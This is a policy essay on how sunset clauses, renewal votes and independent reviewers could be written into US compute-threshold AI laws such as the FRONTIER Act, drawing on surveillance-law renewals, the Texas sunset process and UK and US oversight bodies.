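In the US Congress, a bill usually needs a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. A group too small to repeal a law can therefore be large enough to block its renewal. With a compute rule, that group might represent small developers the rule should never have covered, or the frontier companies it was meant to regulate.

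### What can expire

| What ends | Example | Term | Whom the expiry protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single order | Suspension of a model under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then 90 | The suspended developer |
| A programme | Federal testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 7 years | Developers that must submit models |
| An override of state law | Great American AI Act draft | 3 years | States that want their own rules |
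| A surveillance power | Section 702, as renewed in 2024 | 2 years | People whose messages officials can read |
| A threshold | A hypothetical 10^26 figure that lapses | 3 years | Developers just above it |
| A whole law | Assault-weapons ban of 1994 | 10 years | Everyone the law regulated |

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire soonest, and without a vote in Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce must rescind it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. The Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding, but the summary includes no limit on the number of renewals. For example, a provisional order followed by four final ones would suspend a model for 405 days.

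An expiry date is a weaker safeguard when the official who issued the order can also renew it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. A drafter could require the finding behind each renewal to rest on tests or events since the previous finding, and require a judge to approve a second renewal.

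The U.S. Senate's Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has a sunset clause that covers only the Energy Department's testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A separate section, which has no expiry date, requires developers to take part in the programme and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. It also forbids anyone who hasn't complied from deploying a model above 10^26 operations.

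In the eighth year, a developer could argue that the duty had lapsed, because nobody can take part in a programme that doesn't exist. A hostile official could read the same words as a ban on every new frontier model, because nobody could comply, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A court would probably prefer the developer's reading, but adding a sentence that ends the duties on the same day as the programme would avoid the lawsuit.

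The June draft of the Great American AI Act put a three-year limit on a provision that helps developers. The provision would have banned states from regulating how companies build AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers who wanted to keep the ban after three years would have had to ask Congress to extend it. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still signed a letter opposing the ban, warning that tech companies would use it in court to strike down state measures.

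In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind that state's failed bill, criticising the federal frontier bill: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." However, the summary of the bill's July version gives no expiry date for its override of state laws. The override matters less under Trahan's November outline, which would let stricter state laws stand.

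An override of state laws should end no later than the federal duties that replace them. Suppose Congress added a five-year sunset to the FRONTIER Act's duties but not to the override. In the sixth year, no federal rule would require a frontier developer to undergo an audit or report an incident, and states still couldn't impose new rules.

When a threshold expires, the statute no longer contains a number, so the sunset clause has to supply a replacement. For example, the clause could read, "On January 1, 2030, the threshold becomes 10^27 operations unless Congress has set another figure."

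An end date for funding differs from a sunset clause. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for a federal AI standards centre from 2027 to 2029, but the centre would not close when that authorisation expired. Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisations expire, and in 2024 it gave such programmes more than $500 billion.

### Learning and lobbying

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in a 2007 article on temporary legislation that legislators facing a newly recognised risk should generally prefer laws that expire. They know least when they first act, often just after a disaster. A temporary law lets them see what a rule does and decide later with better information. It also gives them some hold over the agency that runs the programme, which usually knows more than they do and must share some of what it knows to win a renewal. But they have to spend time and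 political effort on passing the law again.

This approach seems well suited to compute rules. Three years of incident reports might show that nearly all serious incidents involved models that companies used internally, and hardly any involved fine-tuned copies of open models. Legislators could then tighten the duty covering internal use and drop the one covering fine-tuned copies.

Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in articles published in 2006 and 2011 that expiry dates give lobbyists a reason to return and legislators repeated chances to collect campaign contributions from them. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. It often renewed the credit in a package with dozens of other expiring tax breaks, which left little opportunity to examine whether the credit had increased research.

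Gersen's argument depends on legislators getting useful information before they vote. Kysar's applies best where a few organisations have much more at stake than everyone else, as in the market for frontier AI. The largest developers would lobby at every renewal, and might ask legislators to lower the revenue threshold so that younger rivals had to pay for the same audits.

### Renewals that kept or widened powers

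Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Members had little time to study its new surveillance powers, so they set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, they made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two. They also added safeguards, including audits by the Justice Department's inspector general.

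Section 215, one of the two provisions that stayed temporary, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006, two months after the renewal, a secret surveillance court accepted that the section allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The public and many of the members who voted didn't know about the collection, so these renewals gave Congress little chance to learn.

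Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. When section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. This is much closer to what Gersen had in mind, though the expiry date doesn't fully explain the ban, because a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful the previous month.

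Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Before the 2024 renewal, the surveillance court had held that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, wasn't the kind of provider that had to cooperate. In that renewal, Congress extended the requirement to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as hotels, restaurants and homes.

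Critics pointed out that these words could cover a commercial landlord or a firm that repairs office routers. The drafters had avoided saying which kind of company they meant because that information was secret. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress didn't do so that year. A compute rule could easily widen in the same way if legislators used a renewal to close a loophole they could describe only vaguely in public.

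The 2024 deadline also gave reformers an opportunity. An amendment to require a warrant before officials searched the collected messages for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Legislators had better information than in 2010. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter piece by Locke Step, reports that a court ruling unsealed in 2023 documented more than 278,000 improper FBI searches.

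None of these renewals proves that a power was needed. Legislators who let a surveillance law lapse risk blame for the next attack, while renewing a useless power carries little electoral risk. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. That figure shows that agencies use the programme heavily, but not that they need to search its data for information about Americans without a warrant.

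### Why laws lapse

The 2024 renewal of section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress extended it until June. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill that would renew section 702 until 2029 and add new controls on FBI searches, but would also ban a central bank digital currency. On June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

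Democrats were also refusing to extend Section 702 because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) explains. Attempts at a temporary extension failed with votes from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The law lapsed at the end of June 12.

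Surveillance hardly changed after the lapse. A court approves the programme each year, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval expires on March 17, 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to comply.

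Other American laws have lapsed for quite different reasons.

| Law | Lapse | Immediate cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault-weapons ban | September 2004 | The House never voted on a renewal | No federal ban since |
| Section 215 | March 2020 | House and Senate failed to agree, and Trump threatened a veto | An older, narrower power returned |
| Chemical-plant security programme | July 2023 | One senator objected to a quick vote | Federal inspections stopped |
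| Cyber information-sharing law | September 2025 | Congress missed the deadline as the government shut down | Congress revived it in November, until the end of January |

Congress came closest to a considered decision on renewal with the assault-weapons ban. A government-funded evaluation in 2004 found that the ban's effects on gun violence were still too small to measure reliably, partly because people could keep the weapons and large magazines they already owned. That March, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then defeated the whole bill by 90 votes to 8. The long fight over gun control probably influenced legislators more than the evaluation did.

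The chemical-plant programme lapsed more or less by accident. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to renew it, which suggests that hardly anyone there thought it useless. The Senate hadn't left time for an ordinary debate, so Rand Paul's objection was enough to block the renewal. The government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites and to check their workers' names against a terrorist watch list.

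The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they warned each other or the government about attacks. It expired after ten years, on the eve of a government shutdown, and the six-week lapse had more to do with a budget dispute than with any judgment about the law.

These are some of the best-known expiries in recent American politics, so we can't use them to estimate how often sunset clauses end useful laws, but they show that laws can lapse by accident. If a compute rule lapsed this way, a developer could skip its safety audit just as its models were becoming dangerous.

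### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas has tried to make renewal routine. Its legislature created the sunset process in 1977, in part because the public often saw state agencies as inefficient and intrusive, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Most agencies come up for review, usually every 12 years, and close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to keep them. The agency first evaluates itself, then the commission's staff study it and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and proposes a bill. An agency that isn't renewed has a year to wind down.

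Most sunset reviews in Texas have left the agency in place. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to about 7% of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54 but merged them or moved their work elsewhere. (A second page from the commission gives 53.) The share of agencies abolished outright must be higher than 7%, because many agencies have been reviewed several times.

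The reviews do change the agencies that survive. Since 2001, 80% of the commission's recommendations for new legislation have become law, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?*. By its own estimate, the commission has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the process to enlarge government. It wants to end the rule that an agency closes unless a bill passes, because that rule makes the bill a convenient place for others to add their own proposals. Reviews also attract people with something to lose. The commission received about 2,500 public comments when it considered deregulating or transferring a number of health-related licensing programmes in 2014 and 2015, according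 to the Texas Comptroller.

The deadlines have also caused problems in Texas. In 2009 legislators went home without renewing several agencies, including the state's transport department, and the governor had to call them back. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill that would have kept the Texas Medical Board open. He wanted to force a special session on issues including which public toilets transgender people could use.

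The most useful part of the Texas model for a compute rule is the staff report that legislators receive before they have to vote. The model requires permanent staff and regular work from legislators. In the late 1970s, 36 American states passed broad sunset laws, but by 1992 only 22 still used them.

### Choosing the term

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a seven-year term. At the fivefold yearly growth assumed earlier, the largest training run would become about 78,000 times larger over that term. A sunset clause short enough to keep up with that growth would expire before anyone could learn from the law, so the compute threshold needs a separate way to adjust. The term of the law should depend on how long it takes to gather evidence and act on it.

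Suppose Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act in March 2027 and large developers had a year to comply. The regulator would have two full years of reports by March 2030, and an evaluator could publish a study by December 2030. A new Congress would convene in January 2031, and the law could expire on June 30, 2031, a little over four years after it passed. A two-year term would end with only one year of reports and no time to study them.

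An expiry date in June of an odd-numbered year also keeps the renewal vote away from December, when Congress passes its largest bills and departing members can still vote. The current fight over section 702 shows how much timing matters. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Trump officials and some Democrats want the outgoing Congress to renew the law first, because the new Congress would probably add stronger warrant requirements. A June date can't prevent an early renewal, but supporters couldn't justify one by saying the law is about to expire.

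### An evaluation before the vote

The statute should require a public evaluation at least six months before the expiry date, and it has to specify what happens if the evaluation is late. A single automatic extension of six months would limit two problems. If the law expired anyway, an evaluator could end it by missing a deadline, but if it continued until the evaluation appeared, the agency could keep its powers by withholding data.

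The history of section 215 suggests also requiring a list of every court ruling or internal legal opinion that has changed the law's reach. Congress would then know before it voted if the Commerce Department had privately decided that a start-up must count the compute used to train an open model it downloaded. The same problem has returned with section 702. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the administration is seeking renewal while withholding a ruling that criticised unlogged searches for Americans' messages.

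The evaluation should also cover whether each duty should end. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend licensing requirements and propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware, but the bill does not direct the department to consider closing the programme. Under those instructions, the department is unlikely to recommend ending its own programme.

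### Renewal inside a larger bill

Senator Warner said in November that the only way to renew section 702 in 2026 was to attach it to something larger. Baratta (2026) writes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters have the annual defence bill in mind. More than two dozen advocacy groups have urged congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of that bill and all other must-pass legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. If it were attached to the defence bill, a member who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the entire bill to object.

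AI bills can also renew unrelated laws. The 269-page June draft included a clause extending the cyber information-sharing law to 2035, as well as provisions on teacher training and liquid cooling.

A statute can't strictly forbid Congress from combining the renewal with other subjects in one bill, because one Congress can't bind the next. It can create a point of order, an objection that any member may raise against such a bill. The Senate could require 60 votes to set the objection aside, as it does for some budget rules. The House can usually waive such rules by a simple majority, so there the point of order would make members vote openly for the combination. State drafters have a stronger tool where the state constitution limits each bill to one subject, as California's and Texas's do.

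A ban on combined bills would make accidental lapses more likely, since a small standalone renewal bill can easily run out of time. The drafter should therefore pair the ban with a guaranteed vote. The clause might read: "If no renewal bill has reached the floor 60 days before expiry, any member may call one up, with debate limited to ten hours." The Senate already uses a similar fast procedure for resolutions that overturn regulations. Such a procedure would have let the Senate vote on the chemical-plant programme despite Paul's objection.

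### The last day

Collection under section 702 could continue for nine months after the law lapsed, so intelligence agencies lost very little when Congress missed the deadline. The extension also removed most of the pressure to reach an agreement. A compute rule probably needs only a short extension, perhaps 90 days, so that auditors can finish audits already under way and Congress can renew the rule if it lapsed by accident.

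A sunset clause could also leave a lighter version of the law in force. When section 215 lapsed, the FBI returned to its narrower, pre-2001 power to obtain records, though it could still use the wider power in investigations that had already begun. In a compute rule, the yearly audits and the power to suspend models could expire while the duty to report serious incidents remained. A company covered by mistake would no longer have to meet its most expensive obligations, and the government would still hear about a stolen frontier model.

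Federal law generally preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary statute expired, unless the statute provides otherwise. A developer therefore couldn't escape a fine by delaying its case past the statute's expiration. State drafters should check whether their state's law has the same rule.

The limits on using and disclosing data need to outlast the rest of the law. If they expired with it, the Commerce Department would still have its files on every covered developer but might no longer have to keep them from tax investigators. The cyber information-sharing law avoided this problem by continuing to protect information that companies had shared before it expired. A compute rule could provide: "The limits on use and disclosure in this Act survive its expiry. The Department shall delete the information within one year, except records needed for a pending case." The one-year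 period lets the Department keep the records in case Congress revives the law after a few weeks, as it did with the cyber law.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no rule on what happens to code or weights after the programme ends. By then, the Energy Department could hold copies of seven years' worth of frontier models.

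## Independent reviewers and required evaluations

An evaluation tied to a renewal vote might come only once every four years, and in that time a compute rule can come to cover much more than frontier development. Legislatures therefore also order reviews that don't depend on an expiry date. Some create a permanent reviewer who reads secret files and reports every year. Others order a single evaluation by a set date, or require the regulator to review its own rule.

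These reviewers differ in their power over the rules they review. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation can criticise a police power but can't suspend it. Someone who writes a single evaluation can't suspend a rule either, and has no further role once the study is published. A regulator reviewing its own rule can change it, as far as the statute allows, but also has the most reason to conclude that the rule is working.

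### What AI laws ask

| Review | Who does it | How often | Does it ask whether coverage is too wide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | Yearly for the lists of high-risk and banned uses; whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Not directly |
| California SB 53, definitions | Department of Technology | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, thresholds | Under secretary of commerce | Every two years | Yes |
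| FRONTIER Act, section 7 | GAO | Yearly | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Department | Twice a year | No |

Article 112, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether to extend the areas of high-risk use or add new ones, but doesn't mention removing any. That provision leans towards expansion, though the yearly review of the same list could recommend a removal. In the 2028 report, the Commission must also state how many companies have entered the market since the Act began to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. The article doesn't single out the 10^25 threshold, though the wider evaluation could cover it.

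California's clause comes closest to requiring the right evaluation. The department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to frontier models, frontier developers and, for the heavier duties, well-resourced frontier developers. It could therefore find that the law covers too many developers or too few, or that compute no longer identifies the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommended making it possible to replace the metric as well as its threshold value.

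Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would have GAO report on the market for organisations that verify very large developers' safeguards, and on whether those organisations are independent of the AI industry, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Their independence is a concern because a verifier with six clients paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if one left over a bad report. Section 8 requires reports on how the government uses emergency orders. GAO could also examine whether the Act covers the right developers if the bill added one sentence to section 7: "The report shall state which covered developers no longer present catastrophic risk, and which developers outside the Act do."

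### The British terrorism reviewer

In 1977 the British government asked Lord Shackleton to assess how effective its temporary terrorism laws were and how they affected liberty. He reported the next year that some powers were much more valuable than others. Ministers accepted some of his recommendations, including a seven-day limit on one of the powers, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Searchlight or Veil* (2014).

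Jonathan Hall, a barrister, has held the post since 2019. He sees classified material and reports every year, and the Home Secretary must put his reports before Parliament. The UK government's *Response to the report on the Terrorism Acts in 2023* describes his job as assessing whether the laws are fair, effective and proportionate. The statute doesn't require ministers to answer him, but by custom they publish a formal reply.

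Those replies make it possible to count the outcomes of his recommendations. The UK government left three of the 28 in his report on 2018 undecided, then settled them a year later in its *Response to the annual report on the operation of the terrorism acts*. Its *Response to the 2021 annual report* gives the figures for the last row.

| Year reviewed | Recommendations | Accepted | Partly accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
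|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2019 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ministers accepted 34 of these 49 recommendations, or 69%. This percentage is a poor measure of whether powers became narrower, because a better form for recording detentions counts the same as the repeal of a power, and ministers may not have carried out every recommendation they accepted.

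The record on particular powers is more mixed. Until 2010 the police could search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything, and in one year they did so more than 200,000 times. Lord Carlile, then the reviewer, repeatedly reported that they should use the power less, but the practice ended only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in January 2010. The judges noted Carlile's repeated criticism and that he had no right to cancel an authorisation. Parliament later replaced the power with a narrower one.

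While David Anderson, Carlile's successor, was reviewer, Parliament cut the maximum time police could hold a traveller for questioning at a port from nine hours to six. He had less success with the list of banned organisations. Lester (2017), in *Government responds to David Anderson’s last terrorism report*, notes that Anderson had to repeat his criticism of how groups are removed from the list. Like a fixed compute threshold, the list kept covering organisations after the reason for banning them had gone.

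Other powers grew while the reviewer was in place. Human Rights Tracker's *Counter-terrorism* reports that a law of February 2019 let police question and detain people who appeared to be working for a hostile state. In 2021 Parliament raised the maximum length of restrictions on unconvicted terrorism suspects from two years to five and lowered the standard of proof. Hall had questioned the case for lowering it. Ministers dropped their original plan for no time limit and an even lower standard, so his objections may have helped soften the change.

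The reviewer himself proposed some extensions. Hall suggested that the government consider changing two terrorism offences so that they covered conduct inside prisons. In the UK government's *Response to Terrorism Acts in 2020*, ministers agreed to legislate and said that in some areas they would go beyond his recommendations on prisons.

### The American oversight board

The United States gave similar work to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has five members from both parties and access to classified files. According to the board's later account, President Obama and the House minority leader asked it to examine the bulk collection of telephone records under section 215 after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures.

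In January 2014 the board found that the programme had no viable legal basis and recommended ending it. According to Free Government Information, the board found no case in which the records had directly helped uncover an unknown terrorist plot. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, voted against the recommendation (IAPP's *PCLOB NSA Phone Program Is Illegal*) and published their reasons.

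The 2015 ban on bulk collection carried out that recommendation, according to PCLOB's *Assessment Report*. The recommendation was only part of the reason for the ban, since the court ruling and the expiry date also pushed Congress to act. In February 2016, nine of the board's 22 recommendations on this programme and on section 702 were still in progress or only partly implemented, the board reported.

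A leak, not a reviewer, exposed the programme after seven years. For most of that time, the country had no working board to review it. The board's full-time chairman took office only in May 2013, weeks before the leak, so it would be unfair to blame the board for not exposing the programme sooner.

#### How it lost its quorum

In January 2025 the Trump administration told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign. One was already leaving. The other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused, and the administration fired them. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members to act. Without them, the board could no longer open or close projects, though staff could continue those already approved, according to The Record. LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could issue statements only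 in her own name.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a district judge found the firings unlawful in May and ordered both men reinstated. On July 1 the D.C. Circuit suspended that order because it thought the government would probably win. The judges reasoned that the president can fire such officers at will unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and that the board's statute did not. The appeal was then put on hold pending a Supreme Court decision in a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

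The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that their board, unlike the commission, advises and doesn't enforce the law. On November 17, their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December.

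#### The staff report of April 2026

The board's staff still published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) before the law came up for renewal. According to a footnote, a full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum had voted on the result. The report praised the programme and the 2024 reforms. FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen 87% in two years, from 57,094 to 7,413, and 98.5% of those made in the first months after the reforms followed the rules.

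The staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little, because officials cited paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report. One critic called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

For anyone interested in how laws spread, the report is weakest on the 2024 change that widened the kinds of company that must cooperate with surveillance. Its public summary says the government "has reported to PCLOB" that it applied the new definition narrowly, but gives the public no way to check this, such as the number of companies added. A classified version contains more information.

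### How often required evaluations happen

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires American agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, and to decide whether to keep, change or drop it. The Act doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", so agencies largely decide which rules are due for review. This makes it hard to calculate what share of the required reviews they complete.

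GAO reported in 2007 that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those the agencies chose to do led to change more often. In 2014, GAO reported that more than 90% of about 250 reviews completed under President Obama's orders had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove a rule.

The contrast doesn't prove that voluntary reviews are better, because an agency will naturally choose to review rules it already wants to change. A required review also covers rules that nobody in the agency wants to reopen. Many of those may be fine, but they could easily include a compute threshold that no longer applies only to frontier development.

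Since 2015, British ministers have generally had to attach a five-year review to regulations affecting business. In the review, the department considers whether the regulation's aims are still appropriate and whether less regulation could achieve them. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of these reviews, has estimated that well under half of those due are completed, and most completed reviews recommend keeping the regulation. A department that misses the deadline faces no penalty, and its regulation stays in force.

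The European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's evaluations in 2018 and thought its system compared well with those of most EU countries. But laws often didn't make clear what kind of review they required, and evaluators often lacked data because nobody had arranged to collect it. The auditors focused on how the Commission ran its reviews, so their findings don't show what share of those reviews led to a change in the law.

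A dispute over who conducts a single evaluation can also delay it. In 2019 Parliament ordered an independent review of Prevent, Britain's programme for steering people away from terrorism, with a report due by August 2020. Human Rights Tracker reports that the government removed its first choice of reviewer, Carlile, in December 2019 after a threatened legal challenge to his appointment, and didn't name his replacement, William Shawcross, until January 2021. Parliament dropped the deadline, and the report came out in February 2023, thirty months late. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they would become 56 times larger during a delay of that length.

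### Whether review makes expansion easier

Critics of standing reviewers argue that a reassuring report helps justify a power that should be narrowed. *Searchlight or Veil* raises this concern in its title. The critics have some grounds for it, because a reviewer who works closely with officials regularly hears about gaps in their powers and may recommend closing them, as Hall did with prison offences. Legislators can then cite the reviewer's approval when they extend the law.

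It's impossible to know whether the British powers would have grown less without a reviewer. But these reviewers also published findings that their governments disliked. Obama's government was still defending bulk collection in court when the board called it unlawful, and British ministers rejected ten of Hall's 28 recommendations in one year. Opponents could also use such findings, as the European court did with Carlile's reports.

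The 2026 staff report did little to help the programme it praised, since section 702 lapsed ten weeks later. The staff also criticise the government. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, they have since faulted the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats for lacking rigour and clarity.

It was also reasonable to ask whether the FBI was searching too little. A compute-rule reviewer should likewise ask whether the rule misses dangerous developers. But the 2026 report lacked anyone with the standing to disagree. In 2014, the board's two dissenters published their objections alongside the majority's findings, so readers could compare them. A single reviewer can't offer a separate dissent, but a statute could require the reviewer to publish the best evidence against each recommendation that would widen the rule.

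### Writing the review clause

After the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal drafter can't rely on a fixed term to protect a reviewer in the executive branch. GAO is safer because it works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for fifteen years, and only Congress can remove him. For that reason, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that he can't carry out the laws. GAO could therefore report that a threshold had become too low, but Congress couldn't authorise it to raise the threshold. A reviewer with that power would have to sit in the executive branch, where the president could probably dismiss her. State constitutions differ, so California may have more freedom to protect a reviewer.

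The clause should say "shall" rather than "may". In 2015 the British Parliament allowed, but did not require, ministers to create a board to support the terrorism reviewer. The UK government's *Government response to Independent Reviewer's report* discussed the plan, but ministers never set up the board.

The statute should separately specify what the reviewer can access, because a reviewer who can read only the regulator's files will learn nothing about developers the regulator overlooked. GAO can already demand records from federal agencies, but the statute would have to let it question developers and see their test results. The reviewer should publish everything except trade secrets and details that would help someone build a weapon, and should disclose how much was left out.

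Ministers customarily answer the British reviewer point by point, a practice worth making a legal duty, perhaps with a 90-day limit. The government could still reject a recommendation, but it couldn't leave one unanswered, and the next report could record whether officials did what they promised.

Data collection should start when the law takes effect. GAO had no comparable figures on cash reports from before 2014, although banks had by then been filing them for four decades. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence for later decisions. A compute rule could do this cheaply by having each developer report its training compute, staff numbers and estimated compliance cost on the registration form from the first year.

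It is harder to choose a consequence for a missing review. Suspending the whole law would let a president who disliked it switch it off by leaving the reviewer's post empty. Doing nothing would repeat the British experience with five-year reviews. A narrower penalty would stop the regulator from widening the law in the meantime:

"If a report is more than 90 days late, the Department may not adopt a rule that brings additional developers under this Act until Congress receives the report, except to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk."

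The clause would have some effect even under the FRONTIER Act, where the under secretary can only raise the thresholds. The under secretary would also define what counts as a substantial modification of a model, and a broad definition could cover developers who had made only small changes to someone else's model.

### What the reviewer should publish each year

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
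| Developers in each tier, and how many entered or left | Whether the rule is spreading |
| Smallest covered training run as a share of the largest | How far behind the frontier the rule reaches |
| Covered developers' revenue, staff and AI spending | Whether small organisations are being drawn in |
| Compliance cost as a share of AI spending, by tier | Whether the duties weigh most on the smallest |
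| Covered developers whose models showed a dangerous ability in tests | Whether the rule covers the risk it was written for |
| Models tested below the threshold, and how many showed the same ability | Whom the rule misses |
| Other agencies' requests for the data, granted and refused | Whether the purpose limit is holding |

Because there are only a few dozen developers, some of these figures would identify a company. The reviewer should therefore publish revenue and spending in broad ranges and give Congress the details in confidence. The reviewer should also get estimates of compliance costs from both developers and regulators, since developers have a reason to exaggerate them and regulators to play them down. Some banks' estimates of the cost of the cash reports, for example, were far higher than the Treasury's.

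Suppose that in 2029 a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers 20 developers. The largest training run took 5 × 10^28 operations, 400 times as many as the smallest, which took 1.25 × 10^26. Twelve of the developers have never trained a model above 10^27, and none of their models has shown a dangerous ability in tests. That would be good evidence for raising the threshold to 10^27. But if two of the twelve had models that could help someone make a pathogen, raising the threshold would exempt both developers from the rule.

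To look for dangerous models that the rule misses, the reviewer could test 20 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. One dangerous result would show that the threshold leaves out some of the risk. Twenty clean results would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because even if 14% of all such models were dangerous, a random sample of 20 would contain none about one time in twenty. With a sample of 60, the chance of finding none would be about the same if 5% were dangerous.

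The reviewer also probably can't test a random sample. Anyone can download and test an open model, but a developer the law doesn't cover could refuse to give the reviewer access to a closed one. The statute could require developers above a tenth of the threshold to provide a model for testing on request, with no other duties. The reviewer should choose the models that score best on general tests of ability, because those are the most likely to be dangerous. It should repeat the tests every year, because better training methods will make last year's clean results out of date.
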